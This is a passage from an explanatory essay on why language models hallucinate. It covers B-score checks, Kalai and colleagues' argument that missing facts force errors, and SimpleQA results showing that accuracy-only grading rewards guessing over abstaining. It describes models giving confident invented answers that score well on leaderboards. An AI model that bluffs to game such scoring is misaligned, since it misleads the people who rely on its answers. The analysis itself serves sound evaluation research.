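The random-choice questions behind the first row had four options, so 0.29 is close to the ideal of 0.25. On subjective questions, GPT-4o kept most of its preference, which the researchers take as a sign that some of these preferences are genuine. For example, it chose Biden every time in both settings when asked to vote in the 2024 US presidential election, for a B-score of 0.

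On easy objective questions the model was nearly always right and had no reason to change. On hard ones, it often settled on one wrong answer in separate conversations and moved between several when it could see what it had already said. That suggests the favourite was partly a habit. It doesn't mean the model found the right answer, and one of the eight models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave its favourite wrong answers slightly more often in the single conversation. (For objective questions, the last column counts only cases in which the favourite answer was wrong.)

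A user can check answers by rejecting any with a B-score above some threshold. The researchers added this check after an ordinary one, such as whether the model's stated confidence was high enough. They then measured how often the two checks together accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. On the researchers' own questions, the combination made the correct decision 9.3 percentage points more often than the ordinary check alone. For three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the paper gives an average gain of 2.9 points in its introduction and 4.8 in its results.

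Most of that gain seems to come from making up for the model's unreliable stated confidence. On the standard tests, B-score added 8.5 points to a check of GPT-4o's stated confidence, but only 0.3 points to a check of how often the answer came up in separate conversations. Asking the question several times had already provided nearly all the benefit. The researchers also searched for the thresholds that performed best, so gains on new questions may be smaller.

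The evidence is also limited because the main test has 36 questions on nine topics, and the models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, date from 2024. Scoring one question takes 60 replies.

B-score also misses the errors that matter most to this debate, the wrong answers a model gives every time. If a model gives 5 as the 50th decimal of pi in 24 of 30 separate conversations but in only nine of 30 turns of a single conversation, its B-score is 0.5, a useful warning because the correct digit is 0. If it gives 5 every time in both settings, its B-score is 0, the same as if it had always been right. A model that always answers "four" about the dog would also score 0.

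### Missing facts

Many confident errors in text are not caused by a familiar answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in the autumn. The answers don't cluster around one date, so "bias" is a poor description of what happens here, which is that the model lacks the fact and makes one up.

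Their paper argues that errors like this are to be expected even if the training text contains no mistakes. The argument compares producing statements with sorting them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half of them random falsehoods, and use the model to sort them by counting a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then, roughly:

rate of false statements produced ≳ 2 × rate of mistakes in sorting

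If a model makes errors on 10% of statements when sorting them into true and false, at least about 20% of the statements it produces should be false. This holds when the model's probabilities roughly match its training text and the subject has many more possible falsehoods than truths. Birthdays are such a subject, with 364 wrong dates for each right one. If someone's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model can do no better than chance at telling the right date from the wrong ones, so nearly all the dates it produces for that person will be wrong.

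We can estimate how many facts are missing from a model's training text from the number that appear in it only once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's first 100 sightings are of species seen only once, about a fifth of future sightings should be of new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear often, and models rarely get them wrong.

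The result covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers could in principle teach it afterwards to say "I don't know". The researchers explain why models still guess by looking at how people grade them.

### Grading that rewards a guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Students also guess in exams, but they learn outside school that bluffing can have bad consequences.

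Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses L points. If an answer has probability p of being right, guessing earns p − L(1 − p) on average and declining to answer earns 0. Guessing scores better on average only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). The model should answer when it is more than 50% sure if the penalty is one point, 75% if it is three points, and 90% if it is nine.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher, but if each right answer adds a point and each wrong answer subtracts one, it scores −51 per hundred questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

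In a later version of the research, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried a simple remedy on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The shares of wrong answers below are the published scores without a penalty minus those with a one-point penalty.

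| | Right: one answer | Right: with the check | Wrong: one answer | Wrong: with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

GPT-5's right answers fell by seven points and its wrong answers by 30. Most people looking something up would accept that trade, but all four models would have dropped on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. The researchers therefore recommend stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question, so that a model can guess when that is harmless and abstain otherwise. With the scoring stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty they tried.

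Without the check, all four models had negative scores even when told of a penalty of three or nine points. They declined more questions as the penalty rose, but they still answered so many wrongly that they would have done better to decline every question.

One could call this a bias too, since it is a systematic lean towards answering, but it doesn't favour a particular answer the way a bias towards four legs does. Blaming the tests also shifts some of the responsibility away from developers. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and this explanation is convenient for a company that trains models to do well on tests. The incentive is real, but a developer can penalise wrong answers in its own training whatever the leaderboards reward.

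### Declining to answer

Recent experiments suggest that this kind of training works. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that giving models a moderate reward for saying "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. Instructions can also work. In a small test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), telling GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini when to abstain eliminated invented answers, but the models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered.

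Models differ enormously in how readily they decline to answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models to assign 200 invented microbe names to groups, with "NA" as an explicit option for unknown species. Overall, 33.6% of the replies assigned a group to a nonexistent species, and the rate for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 92%. GPT-5 correctly rejected 97.5% of the names, and the much smaller GPT-5 nano did best, with 99.5%. A model evidently doesn't need to know much microbiology to recognise that a species name is unfamiliar.

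Abstaining is easier when a question is about an unknown microbe, and the model has nothing to go on, than when the question has a familiar but wrong answer. The check in the *Nature* paper works because invented facts tend to vary, so asking again exposes them. When a model falls back on a familiar answer, its attempts usually agree, as they did on VLMBias, so a model that answers "the boy's mother" twice passes the check. Rewarding "I don't know" may not help much either, because it teaches a model to decline when it is unsure, and a model that has recognised a famous riddle may not be unsure at all.

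The causes can also combine. A model that hasn't learned the 50th decimal of pi may fall back on a favourite digit, and grading that rewards guessing encourages it to give that digit instead of declining. Bias explains why it chose that digit but not why it answered. When a model gets someone's birthday wrong, lack of knowledge is a better excuse than bias, and would be a good one if the model had said it didn't know. Lack of knowledge can't excuse a wrong answer to the surgeon riddle, because the answer is in the question.
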